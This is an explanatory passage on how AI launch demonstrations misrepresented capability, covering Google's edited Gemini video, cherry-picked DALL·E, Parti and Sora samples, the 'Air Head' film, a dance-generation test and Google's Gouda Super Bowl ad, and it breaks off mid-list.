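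A chatbot with access to the right document can still summarize it incorrectly. Bing had access to Gap's results when it misstated them. Zhao and colleagues explained that the model generates its summary instead of copying facts from the document. Any number in the summary can therefore be wrong.

Careful professional writers make similar mistakes in sentences that read well, and editors miss them. In his article on the chatbots' errors, Gordon wrote that Bard had credited Webb with being the first to discover an exoplanet, and that the Very Large Telescope had made that discovery in 2004. But Bard's answer was about pictures, and astronomers had been discovering exoplanets by other methods since the 1990s. Olson wrote that Alphabet's shares had balanced out by the end of the day, but they closed down 7.7%.

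The audience affects which errors come to light. Google's clip got more than a million views on Twitter within days, and some viewers were astronomers who already knew the answer. Bing's errors went unnoticed until someone read Gap's report, because hardly anyone knows the company's adjusted operating margin from memory. The Bard error drew far more attention, but a false sales forecast could have done more harm to someone who acted on it.

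Similar errors occurred outside the demonstrations. Willison (2023) reported on 18 February that Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, had tested Bing on questions about the news and found important mistakes. For example, Bing dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February when it had happened on the 3rd. The launch demos were representative of the products in that both contained errors, though the companies hadn't intended this and most viewers didn't notice the errors.

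Google's later advice to users fit the evidence better than its advertisement did. In July 2023 Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google in the UK, said that Bard was "not really the place" to look up specific facts, according to Fortune (2023), and advised people to check its answers with an ordinary search engine. The telescope clip had shown a parent using Bard to look up specific information and had not shown a second search.

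## Google's edited Gemini hands-on video

On 6 December 2023, ten months after the Bard launch, Google introduced Gemini, a multimodal model, meaning it accepts pictures and other media as well as text. A six-minute video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", appeared to show somebody talking aloud with a model that watched their hands and answered at once. Google's staff had actually typed the prompts, attached still pictures and added the voices later. Critics questioned how much help Gemini had received and whether the conversation had ever taken place, but few people disputed the answers themselves.

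### What viewers saw

After a few lines of introductory text, the screen splits between footage of a table on the left and Gemini's words on the right, while a human voice and a synthetic one converse. Boing Boing's *Watch Google's Gemini AI show off its capabilities in mind-blowing demo* (2023) described the scenes that day as a live exchange. As the person draws on a sticky note, Gemini comments on a squiggly line, then a bird and finally a duck. When the person produces a blue rubber duck, Gemini says, "What the quack?" It suggests a game in which the person points at countries on a map. It finds a ball of paper under one of three cups after the person shuffles them, and it recognizes rock-paper-scissors and hand shapes representing a butterfly and a dog.

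Sundar Pichai shared the video and wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The video had a million views within about a day. Boing Boing concluded that Gemini would "leapfrog" ChatGPT if it was as powerful on release as it appeared in the video.

### What Gemini received

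Google explained part of its method in a post for developers, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), on the day of the launch. The post showed Gemini's answers to prompts that combined still pictures with typed text. Some prompts also contained worked examples.

The technology news site TechCrunch and the BBC article *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared scenes in the video with Google's account of how it made them. The table combines their findings with the prompts in the post.

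| Scene | In the video | What Gemini received |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | A hand makes the gestures in silence | Pictures of all three gestures and the text "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." |
| Three drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth | "Is this the correct order?" | "Is this the right order? Consider the distance from the sun", and a request to explain its reasoning |
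| World map | "Based on what you see, come up with a game idea" | The rules of the game and a sample round about Greenland |
| Rubber duck | The person squeezes the duck and it squeaks | A picture of the duck, then typed text explaining that it squeaks |

In the first scene, Gemini seems to work out from a few movements that it is watching a game. Chen also gave it the gestures one at a time. It took the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and the two extended fingers for the number two. TechCrunch inferred that Gemini had to see all three gestures at once, but a person couldn't identify the game from a single fist either. The hint "it's a game" matters more, because three hand shapes in a row could otherwise be counting or sign language.

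The video omits the part of the planets question that specifies order by distance from the sun. Gemini answered Sun, Earth, Saturn, which is correct by distance, but the order by size would be Sun, Saturn, Earth. A viewer would therefore credit Gemini with guessing which order the person had in mind. TechCrunch also wondered whether Gemini had needed help to recognize the drawings. The prompt in the post names only the sun, so Gemini apparently recognized Earth and Saturn by itself.

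The map scene differs most from Google's account. In the video, Gemini answers the request for a game idea by proposing "guess the country". In the post, a person had already written the game into the prompt, with instructions for Gemini to think of a country and give a clue that fitted no other country. The user would then point at a map. The prompt also included a sample round with a wrong guess, Canada, followed by the right one, Greenland. Gemini then wrote a clue about kangaroos and koalas and correctly identified Brazil and then Australia as the person pointed to them. That is a good result for reading a picture, but the BBC pointed out that it is not the same as inventing the game.

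### The cup trick, step by step

The cup trick looked like the best evidence that Gemini could follow events over time. Chen's version broke it into written steps:

1. The prompt numbered the three positions and gave the starting state as "empty, empty, ball".
2. It showed pictures of a swap between positions 2 and 3 and stated the result, "empty, ball, empty".
3. It showed a swap between positions 1 and 2 and stated the result, "ball, empty, empty".
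4. It showed a third swap, and Gemini had to name the two positions and give the new state.

Gemini correctly answered "1 and 3" and "empty, empty, ball". But the prompt had already given the ball's position after the second swap, so Gemini had to track only one more swap. Only three pairs of positions can be swapped, and the examples had used two of them. A model could therefore have named the right swap by picking the remaining pair, without using the pictures.

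Chen admitted that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The post doesn't give a success rate. A fair test would have used many random sequences of swaps, including ones that left the ball where it was, and counted the correct answers.

By its own description, the post covers "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, and it isn't a full transcript. Some details differ from the video. In the video, Gemini says "I know what you're doing!" before naming rock-paper-scissors, but the reply in the post doesn't include those words. By Boing Boing's account, the video's clue about Australia also mentioned the Great Barrier Reef, which the clue in the post does not. Google may have run similar prompts more than once and used different outputs in the video and the post, or someone may have reworded the lines for the video.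 Outsiders therefore can't be sure which prompt produced each line in the video. The post also omits the duck scene, which led TechCrunch to doubt that scene too.

### What Google disclosed, and where

Google made four disclosures in or beside the video:

- **Introductory text on screen.** Google wrote that it had been testing Gemini by "showing it a series of images", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo*.
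- **A note on screen at the start.** It read "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the law firm Kelley Drye.
- **A note in the YouTube description.** It stated that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". Latency is the wait between a prompt and the reply. Viewers had to click "more" to see the note.
- **A link to the developer post.** This was also in the hidden part of the description, which invited people to explore Google's "prompting approaches". A viewer with no interest in writing prompts had little reason to click on it.

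The next table shows which facts a person could learn from each place.

| Fact | On screen | In the description | In the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google shortened parts of the exchange | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini took longer to reply than it seemed to | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini received still pictures | Only "a series of images" | No | Yes |
| People typed the prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Some prompts contained hints or worked examples | No | No | Yes |
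| Gemini sometimes failed the cup trick | No | No | Yes |
| Which version of Gemini produced the replies | No | No | No |
| How many tries the replies took | No | No | No |

The on-screen text came closest to disclosing that Google had used still pictures, but its mention of a series of images could also describe a video. The blogger behind Pixel Envy read the text and the latency note and still expected "a real experience albeit sped up". The blogger felt cheated, though they thought Google hadn't lied on the most literal reading. The latency note didn't give the length of the delays, so even people who found it couldn't tell whether Google had cut one second or thirty. SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video of its new Gemini large* (2023) observed that someone who only watched the video might not be able to learn any of this, even if they read the small print.

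The video didn't say which version of Gemini it showed, which mattered because Gemini came in three sizes. People who tried it in Bard that week got Gemini Pro, the middle one. The video probably showed Ultra, the largest, which Google didn't plan to release until the following year. SiliconANGLE reported that one user asked the new Bard for a six-letter French word and got one with five letters. Someone who had just watched the video might have thought the same model gave that answer.

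One part of the video showed Gemini combining pictures with text in its replies. Chen demonstrated this with balls of pink and blue yarn. Gemini suggested crochet animals and generated pictures of them. The post warned that the feature would not be ready in the first version people could try.

### How Google replied

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson was the first to report the difference between the video and how it was made, in *Google's Gemini looks remarkable, but it's still behind OpenAI*. When she asked Google about it, a spokesperson said the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Google had put most of the evidence online, but hardly anyone had connected it with the video. The forum post *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* had recommended the "fun and impressive demo video" and was updated on 8 December with a warning that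 it was "potentially misleading".

TechCrunch called the video "faked" in a headline and kept the word after a Google spokesperson asked for a change. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* objected particularly to the term "hands-on", which reviewers use when they show how a product behaves in ordinary use.

Google's representatives defended the video in somewhat different ways. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "shows real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that Google had made it to show the model's range and "to inspire developers". Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on 7 December, "All the user prompts and outputs in the video are real, shortened for brevity." He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Google called it "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities" in a statement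 to CNBC, quoted in TechSpot's *Outcry ensues after Google edits Gemini AI demo video*.

Four days later, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice-president in charge of Bard, went further, telling a *Fortune* conference that "the video is completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She acknowledged that Google had shortened parts of it and said that the company had disclosed this in the video.

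Bloomberg and The Information reported that some Google employees criticized the video, and staff shared jokes about it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). One employee told Bloomberg that it gave "an unrealistic picture of how easy it is to coax impressive results" from Gemini, as quoted in *Google Found Faking It, Lambasted Over Gemini AI Demo Video* (Young, 2023). This criticism is narrower than the charge of fakery and concerns the effort needed to get good results. A developer who copied the short questions from the video might have got worse answers than the ones on screen.

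Investors seemed untroubled. Alphabet's shares rose 5% after the announcement, according to TheWrap's *Google’s Gemini Marketing Trick*. However, Google had also published test scores that put Gemini Ultra slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Were all the prompts and outputs real?

The defence is partly right. Even TechCrunch accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated the replies, so the video was better evidence than a mock-up with lines written by a designer. But the video could still present a false exchange by pairing a real question with Gemini's answer to a different one. In the planets scene, the viewer hears a short question followed by an answer that, judging by the post, Gemini gave to a longer and more helpful question.

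Google's phrase "shortened for brevity" also covers cutting hints from prompts, which misleads viewers more than trimming a long reply does. The ten words cut from the planets question included the explanation of what "order" meant, and leaving them out saved only a few seconds in a six-minute video.

Vinyals offered the best evidence for Google's side, a clip of Gemini answering in a tool for developers. TheWrap reported that some brief prompts in the clip worked exactly like the longer ones in the post. If so, some of the hints may have been unnecessary, and the employee's complaint would apply to fewer scenes. But in the planets example, TechCrunch noticed that the clip replaced the hint about distance with opening instructions that told Gemini it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of the objects. The clip also used still pictures and typed text, so it couldn't show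 that Gemini was able to hold the conversation in the video.

Interpreting live video is harder than interpreting stills in ways that a viewer wouldn't notice. A ten-second recording at 30 frames per second contains 300 pictures. A person who picks out three that clearly show a fist, an open hand and two fingers has already found the moments that matter. A live system would have to find them itself, and judge when the person gesturing had finished and when to speak. The lack of spoken input matters less, because other programs could already turn speech into text.

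The footage is therefore evidence that Gemini could interpret selected pictures with typed help at least once. It isn't evidence that Gemini could hold a live conversation, because none took place. It also doesn't show how reliably Gemini could interpret the pictures. Assembly's *Google faces backlash for fabricating AI interactivity* reported that researchers had edited together successful responses, and none of Google's replies included the number of failures.

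Olson wrote that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had reproduced many of the abilities in the video with Gemini's main rival, OpenAI's paid chatbot ChatGPT Plus. The BBC concluded that, given the stills and typed prompts, Gemini's abilities were very similar to GPT-4's. Gemini looked new largely because of the live conversation, which Google had created by editing. Olson thought that Gemini was ahead in following the ball under the cups and in recognizing a crab from an unfinished dot-to-dot picture. But the prompt in the post gave Gemini more help with the cup trick than with any other scene.

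Hsiao's "completely real" is the hardest reply to defend. The on-screen note mentioned shortening, but neither it nor the description mentioned typing. Vinyals's statement was more careful, since a video of what future products "could look like" is an illustration. Google could have avoided most of the criticism by saying at the start that the video was an illustration. TechCrunch wrote that nobody would have objected to a label calling it a "stylized representation" of the researchers' tests. Pixel Envy suggested first showing Gemini process a still frame in real time, with its actual output, and then showing the simplified version. It thought this would have been just as amazing.

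### The advertising inquiry of 2024

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, later opened an inquiry into the video as part of its routine monitoring. It asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts and how quickly it replied, which were the main points of the dispute in December 2023.

On 12 September 2024, the National Advertising Division (NAD) announced that it had closed the case without reviewing the claims on their merits (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). Google had agreed to unlist the standalone video, so that it would no longer appear in search results, and not to post it on other channels. People could still watch it together with the developer post. Google said it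 was "pleased to accept" the resolution.

The NAD did not decide whether Google had misled people or how the law on mock-ups would apply. It treats the claims as though it had recommended that Google discontinue them, but only as a procedural rule for checking compliance.

Kelley Drye quotes a passage from the decision in which the NAD wrote that it was "not concerned" that the video would mislead consumers who viewed it with the post. That suggests the problem was that people could watch the video without its explanation. The remedy put the two together, but it came nine months after the launch. The BBC had counted 1.6 million views in the first days, and most of those viewers had presumably formed their impression of Gemini long before the remedy.

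### When live conversation arrived

In May 2024, five months after the video, Google let visitors to its I/O conference try Project Astra, a prototype that accepted speech and live video together. A writer for the company's blog described the experience in *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*. The setup resembled the one in the Gemini video, with the writer showing objects such as a banana to an overhead camera.

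Google released spoken conversation to the public as Gemini Live in August 2024, a month before the NAD announced the end of its inquiry. It began adding live camera input to the Gemini app in spring 2025. In 2026 a Google DeepMind engineer demonstrated real-time conversation with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, in a conference talk (Schaeff, 2026, *From Transcription to Live Music*).

These products support Vinyals's description of the video as a picture of what people could build, and they make it unfair to call the live conversation a fantasy. But they don't show that the video fairly represented the model Google had just announced in December 2023 and was asking people to judge. A developer who chose Gemini over GPT-4 that month because of the video would have waited a year or more to build something similar. The later products also used different models, so they can't show whether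 the 2023 version could have followed the cups without typed notes on where the ball was.

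## Image and video generators: from DALL·E to Sora

The makers of an image or video generator can make it look far better than it is by leaving out the bad outputs. They don't have to edit anything, whereas Google had to edit its Gemini video to turn still pictures into a conversation.

Selection is especially effective when people judge the output by eye. Someone can pick the best of 30 small pictures in a few seconds, while reading 30 essays takes hours. The person choosing also notices the same faults that the audience would, such as extra fingers and melted faces, so picking the best-looking picture removes them. The best-written chatbot answer can still contain factual errors that an outsider could catch, as an astronomer could with Bard's answer about the telescope. A Christmas-sweater-wearing hedgehog picked from many pictures leaves an outsider little to check, because the picture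 makes no factual claim.

### Grids of unselected pictures

Many papers on image generators print their best pictures and also a grid of outputs captioned "random samples", "uncurated" or "non-cherry-picked". Readers can use the grid to estimate how often the generator fails. If 16 of 64 randomly drawn pictures have an obvious fault, the true share of faulty pictures is probably between 15% and 37%. Readers can also see from the grid whether the generator draws nearly the same picture every time, which a single sample can't show.

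Researchers who follow this custom still choose the prompts and settings. Small images make minor faults hard to see, and someone could generate several random grids and publish the best-looking one.

### DALL·E: the best of 512

OpenAI announced DALL·E, a model that draws pictures from captions, on 5 January 2021. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021) explains that the model works much like a language model. It treats a picture as a 32 × 32 grid of tokens and generates the 1,024 tokens one at a time, after the caption. One caption can therefore produce many different pictures.

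OpenAI's launch post, *DALL·E* (2021), had interactive panels with 32 pictures for each caption. OpenAI had generated 512 pictures per caption and kept the 32 that a second model, CLIP, scored as the closest matches to the caption. "We do not use any manual cherry-picking," OpenAI wrote, except for the "thumbnails and standalone images" outside the panels, so people had picked the pictures that a visitor could see without opening a panel.

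Readers can use these numbers to correct for the selection. The top 32 of 512 is one picture in 16, so if CLIP ranked perfectly, a model that failed 15 times out of 16 could still produce a panel of 32 good pictures. The paper mostly shows only the top picture. By the best-of-n formula, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 99% chance of producing at least one good picture in 512, although CLIP would still have to rank it first.

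Ramesh and colleagues also used two automatic scores to measure how quality changed with the number of candidates. One of them, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares statistical features of thousands of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Both scores improved clearly as the number of candidates rose to 32, and more slowly after that. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that reranking "can have a dramatic impact on sample quality". A user could therefore have come fairly close to the published quality with 32 tries and access to CLIP, but not reliably with one try.

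OpenAI disclosed that a machine selected the images, and it gave the number of candidates and the selection rule, which did not depend on anyone's taste. For one set of pictures, the paper's assurance is stronger than the launch post's. Ramesh and colleagues report no manual cherry-picking of "either the captions or the samples" in their comparison of DALL·E with earlier generators, which used captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The post's assurance covers only the samples, and OpenAI wrote the post's captions itself.

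Reranking also affects comparisons between models. In a test against an earlier generator, DF-GAN, a majority of human judges found DALL·E's picture more realistic 90% of the time. CLIP had again chosen each DALL·E picture from 512 candidates, so the votes measure DALL·E and CLIP together.

OpenAI acknowledged failures that remained after selection. For the caption "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog", DALL·E sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. OpenAI wrote that when a caption described several objects in different colours, rewording it without changing its meaning would "often yield no correct interpretations". If that was the result after 512 tries, DALL·E must have got those captions right very rarely, unless CLIP failed to select the correct pictures.

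The public could not run DALL·E to see what a single try produced. When OpenAI announced its successor, DALL·E 2, in April 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted pictures generated from prompts that Twitter users suggested. OpenAI therefore could not prepare the prompts in advance, though Altman could still choose which ones to use.

### Growing a cherry tree

In June 2022 Google researchers introduced an image generator called Parti in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, which gave an unusually full account of how people find good prompts. The researchers labelled their most impressive pictures "selected" and wrote that these pictures "do not typically represent" what a user would get from a single request.

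They called the process behind those pictures "growing the cherry tree". Someone tries a prompt, looks at all the outputs, and then makes the prompt harder if the pictures are good or rephrases it if they are bad. After many rounds, the prompt suits the model, and several of the outputs may be excellent. A count of the outputs for that final prompt would leave out the work of finding it. The researchers printed one such search with two pictures at each step, the best and the worst of the eight that a ranking program had scored highest.

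Other pictures in the paper were also selected, although they are labeled "non-cherry-picked". Parti generated 16 pictures for each prompt, and a program chose the top one. The label means only that no person changed the program's choice. A reader who took it to mean "first try" would overestimate Parti unless they noticed the number 16 elsewhere in the caption.

### Sora's launch clips

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI introduced Sora, which makes videos up to a minute long from a text prompt. The launch page, *Sora*, ends with "All videos on this page were generated directly by Sora without modification." This rules out the kind of editing that Google had done two months earlier, but not selection. OpenAI did not report how many clips it had generated or how many prompts it had tried.

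At first, OpenAI gave access to Sora only to red teamers, who test a model for possible harms, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else had to judge it by the company's clips.

The page has 48 prompts with clips, five of which OpenAI marked as examples of weaknesses. In one, wolf pups appear from nowhere as a litter plays on a gravel road. In another, archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that doesn't behave like a rigid object. The others show a runner moving implausibly, a basketball that explodes after going through the hoop, and a grandmother blowing out birthday candles. OpenAI also warned in the text that a person in a video might bite a cookie without leaving a mark, and that Sora could confuse left and right.

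By showing some failures, OpenAI did better than Google had in the Gemini video. But the five clips only illustrate kinds of failure and don't show how often they happen. They make up about 10% of the 48 clips, and nothing on the page suggests that Sora failed only 10% of the time.

Many of the prompts were also easy to satisfy. Thousands of different clips would fit "Borneo wildlife on the Kinabatangan River", and any lively movement would do for "A cartoon kangaroo disco dances". A viewer could see that the kangaroo looked good but could not tell whether Sora could follow precise instructions.

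When researchers at Meta compared their own video generator with Sora in *Movie Gen* (2024), they assumed that OpenAI's public clips were the best of an unknown number, so they picked their own clips too. That was fairer than comparing typical clips with the best ones, but it could show only which company's selected clips were better. For their own test prompts, they released unselected videos.

### The film "Air Head"

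OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a post of first impressions published on 25 March 2024, presented short works by artists with early access. The best known was "Air Head", by shy kids, a three-person production company in Toronto. The film runs less than a minute and a half and is about a man with a yellow balloon for a head.

Patrick Cederberg, who handled the film's post-production, described the work in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). All the pictures came from Sora, and the work took one and a half to two weeks. The team treated the film like a documentary, generating a lot of footage and finding the story in the editing. Cederberg estimated the ratio of footage generated to footage used at "probably 300:1".

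The 300:1 figure is rough, and Cederberg warned, "My math is bad". That ratio would mean seven and a half hours of footage for a minute and a half of film, or at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds. But Cederberg also spoke of "hundreds of generations at 10 to 20 seconds a piece", and 500 clips of 15 seconds would give a ratio of only about 83:1. Both ratios also include the unused parts of clips that made it into the film. If a shot used four seconds of a 20-second clip, trimming alone would account for 5:1, so 300:1 doesn't mean that 299 clips in 300 were useless.

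The team also changed many of the clips they kept:

| What viewers saw | What Sora produced | What shy kids did |
|---|---|---|
| The same yellow balloon in every shot | Balloons that changed colour, some with faces | Isolated and recoloured the balloon and removed the faces |
| A balloon with no string | Often a string hanging down the man's shirt | Removed the string |
| Movement at normal speed | Many clips that looked like slow motion | Changed the speed |
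| The camera rising from the man's jeans to the balloon | A view that always included the balloon | Generated a tall picture and moved a cropped frame up it |
| A sharp picture with a film look | Clips at a low resolution, 480p | Enlarged them with another AI tool, adjusted the colours and added grain and flicker |

The team supplied the music and the balloon man's voice. They did not combine several takes into one shot, and fxguide reported that the shots of the balloon drifting over a motor race appeared much as Sora had generated them.

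The first row of the table matters most because, to someone judging Sora, the finished film appeared to show an ability the model lacked. Sora could keep an object consistent within a clip but had no way to carry it over to the next. To make up for this, shy kids wrote very detailed descriptions of the man's clothes and the balloon, then corrected what still didn't match.

OpenAI's post now explains that the artists edited the videos and "had the freedom to modify the content Sora generated". It is unclear whether the post included this explanation at first. Futurism wrote that OpenAI had presented "Air Head" without a disclaimer about extra editing, and Tom's Guide's *Remember the ballon head Sora video* said that viewers had been led to think the clips were "as generated". A week before the film appeared, OpenAI had posted a Sora clip of an elephant made of leaves on TikTok with the words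 "without modification", according to Dataconomy (2024). Viewers who had seen that label had some reason to expect that "Air Head" was also unmodified.

In late April, DW's *'Air Head'* (2024) described the film as "entirely generated by artificial intelligence" and reported that Sora delivered a video within seconds, although Cederberg had said each clip took 10 to 20 minutes.

The correction came from the filmmakers, who seem to have had nothing to hide. They gave the interview and released a video about how they made the film. In the video, the director, Walter Woodman, called Sora "very much a slot machine as to what you get back", as quoted in DIY Photography's *Sora AI isn’t a ‘magic trick’*.

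### Don't artists always discard most of their work?

Photographers keep a few frames from a day's shooting, and documentary makers cut most of their footage. TechRadar defended "Air Head" with a similar argument, saying viewers were wrong to think less of Sora after learning about the editing. Tom's Guide also considered the workflow normal and objected only to OpenAI's lack of transparency.

The defence holds for "Air Head" as a film. Throwing away hundreds of clips, like rewriting a script, takes nothing from an audience that wants a good story. The defence also holds for the claim that three people with Sora could make such a film in two weeks without a camera, because they did, and the two weeks included making the discarded clips and the repairs.

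The comparison with documentary filmmaking fails when the film is used as evidence of how Sora responds to a prompt, just as the comparison with ordinary editing failed for the *Guardian*'s GPT-3 essay. A documentary maker discards footage because the subject was dull or the light was poor, but when shy kids discarded a clip because the balloon had a face on it, they were removing a mistake Sora had made.

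Users also pay for the clips they discard. When OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December 2024, its cheaper plan allowed up to 50 clips a month at 480p, the resolution shy kids had used. A subscriber would need ten months to generate 500 clips on that plan. The more expensive plan allowed ten times as many clips a month. To decide which plan to buy, if any, a customer who wanted to make something like "Air Head" needed to know how many tries it took.

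### What the public got

The model OpenAI released in December was a different version from the one that had made the February launch clips. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes the new version, Sora Turbo, as much faster and gives a limit of 20 seconds per clip. Subscribers could test this version but couldn't check whether the February clips had been typical of the earlier model. OpenAI warned that the new version "often generates unrealistic physics and struggles with complex actions over long durations".

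Public access let outsiders run tests without picking the results. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), a paper on a rival generator, compared several models on 100 prompts, using one video per prompt "to ensure fairness". Ten professional evaluators judged the videos without knowing which model had made them. On a separate automatic benchmark, the rival, which cost about $200,000 to train, came within 0.69 percentage points of OpenAI's Sora. The comparison comes from a competitor, and a small gap on a benchmark can hide differences that viewers would notice. Still, it suggests that by March 2025 Sora's lead was much smaller than it had looked in the launch clips a year earlier.

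OpenAI announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and chose difficult movements to demonstrate it. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists Olympic gymnastics routines, backflips on a paddleboard and a figure skater's triple axel with a cat on her head. OpenAI added that the model "makes plenty of mistakes" but again did not say how many tries the examples took.

### Asking for a particular dance

In January 2026, journalists at The Markup and CalMatters published a test of whether video generators could produce a specific series of movements. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes nine prompts, each naming a dance. The dances included the Macarena, the chicken dance, the Renegade from TikTok, a folklórico dance from Jalisco in Mexico and the bird dance of the Cahuilla, a Native American people in California. The journalists submitted each prompt once to Sora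 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3, and got 36 videos.

A reviewer marked every video as a pass or a fail on six questions, with help from a second reviewer where needed:

- Did the main figure dance at all?
- Did it perform the dance in the prompt?
- Did its appearance stay the same?
- Were its movements possible for a human body?
- Did the setting match the prompt?
- Did the camera angle match the prompt?

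Dancers who knew the cultural dances checked those videos, and the journalists compared the popular dances with videos on YouTube.

A figure danced in 35 of the 36 videos, and the other, from Kling, showed the lower half of a body doing side lunges. None showed the dance in the prompt. Emily Clarke, a member of the Cahuilla Band of Indians, said that none of the attempts at the bird dance came "anywhere close". Eleven videos also had glitches, such as limbs that liquefied and re-formed or a head that turned separately from its body. But The Markup had seen more and worse glitches in its first tests in late 2024.

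Many of the videos would still have looked good in a launch reel. The choreographer Emma Andre called Veo's attempt at an exercise from the Horton technique, a style of modern dance, "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not contain the movement in the prompt. Viewers who don't know the dance can tell whether a body moves naturally, but not whether it is doing the right movement.

The test was small, and one try per prompt can miss a rare success. Zero successes in nine attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 28% for any one generator. Pooling all 36 attempts lowers the limit to 8%, if the dances were equally difficult and the generators equally capable. Even at 8%, a company could get a correct dance for an advertisement after enough tries. But bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the journalists also tried detailed, step-by-step instructions and the videos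 were no more accurate.

The prompts may have put some generators at a disadvantage. The journalists had ChatGPT rewrite them to suit Sora 2's guidelines but did not adapt them for the other three generators. Sora 2's filter also rejected three prompts until the journalists removed details such as the singer Charli XCX's name from a request for the "Apple" dance. They did not start from a photograph, a common way to make dance videos, or test specialised models for human movement.

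Later research has looked at related problems without repeating the test. Fang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScore*, gave 13 video generators 102 prompts covering 51 kinds of movement, such as ballet and parkour. Even convincing clips often had jitter, impossible poses or drifting movement. But *HumanScore* measures whether a body could move as the clip shows, so a smooth performance of the wrong dance could score well. Fang and colleagues also dropped movements that consistently failed in early trials, which probably makes the generators look better than they would on an unfiltered list.

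Two other papers from 2026 suggest that specialised training on dance helps. *DanceCrafter* (2026) found general-purpose models of body movement "insufficient" for following detailed descriptions of a dance. *OmniDance* (2026) introduced a video generator trained on dance clips and reported that its movement was more dance-like than that of three general video generators. Both papers promoted their own systems, and neither tested the four generators in The Markup's article.

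Companies have released newer generators since then. ByteDance's report on its own model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), scores it against Kling 3.0, the successor to the 2025 Kling models, on how well they follow prompts, but the scores don't cover named dances. The Markup's result is good evidence about the generators on sale in late 2025, but it may no longer hold for the best ones at the end of 2026. The journalists published their prompts and all 36 videos, so anyone can run the same test on a newer generator. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

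## Google's cheese advert and Apple's Siri demonstration

Sora generated the clips that OpenAI selected for its launch, but in two other campaigns, people came to doubt whether the product had produced what the advert showed. In early 2025, Google published a Super Bowl advert in which Gemini appeared to write a product description that had been on a shop's website for more than four years. Apple spent months advertising new features for Siri, its voice assistant, that customers could not use until 2026.

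### The Gouda advert

Google made 50 adverts to promote Gemini in Workspace, its office software, each about a small business in a different US state. Each advert was due to run in the business's home area during the Super Bowl on 9 February 2025, according to Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad*. The Wisconsin advert featured the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart, a shop in Milwaukee, who calls himself "the worst writer ever". Android Authority's *Sounded Gouda, but wasn't* (2025) quotes his prompt to Gemini, which asks for "a description of Smoked Gouda that would appeal to cheese lovers".

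According to the on-screen description, Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Nate Hake, a travel blogger who saw the advert online before the game, called this "unequivocally false". The number is implausible, though nobody has good worldwide figures for each variety of cheese. Ivanova (2025), in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google’s Gemini AI contained a whopper*, reported that mozzarella and cheddar lead in the United States and that Gouda isn't in the top ten. Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, thought Gouda was probably the most common variety in international trade but almost certainly not the most widely eaten.

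Small print under the answer described Gemini as a "creative writing aid" whose output was "not intended to be factual", according to The Verge's first report, *Google's AI Super Bowl ad is wrong about cheese*. The disclaimer didn't suit the scene, because the owner was writing a product description for customers, who expect such descriptions to be true.

Jerry Dischler, the Google executive in charge of cloud applications, replied to Hake that the figure was "not a hallucination". He wrote that Gemini was "grounded in the Web" and that "multiple sites" gave the same figure. CNN's *Google’s AI-generated Super Bowl cheese ad has some holes* (2025) traced the figure to Cheese.com, the first result in a Google search, but CNN had trouble finding a second site that used it. Even if Dischler was right, he had only explained the source of the error. As with Bard's telescope answer two years earlier,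 nobody at Google seems to have checked a factual statement in the company's publicity.

Google then removed the figure from the advert. The edited video kept its YouTube address and original date, 30 January, with no note of the change, according to Futurism. Google told the BBC that it had asked the shop's owner what he would do about the error, and that he had suggested having "Gemini rewrite the product description without the stat". Google said it had therefore "updated the user interface to reflect what the business would do", according to the statement quoted in the BBC's *Google remakes Super Bowl ad after AI cheese gaffe*. Google did not say whether Gemini had written the new version.

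### A description from 2020

After the edit, Roth reported in The Verge article *Google faked Gemini AI output in Super Bowl ad* that an archived copy of the shop's website from August 2020 contained the same description, including the false figure. The more serious problem was that Gemini could not have written the original text, because Google didn't launch its chatbot, at first called Bard, until 2023.

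Coincidence is not a realistic explanation. Even a model with a 90% chance of producing the same word as the old text at every step would reproduce a 50-word description only about once in 200 tries.

Dupré, in *Google’s Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Shows Its AI Simply Plagiarizing Existing Web*, listed three other explanations:

- Google faked the scene and displayed the shop's old text as Gemini's answer.
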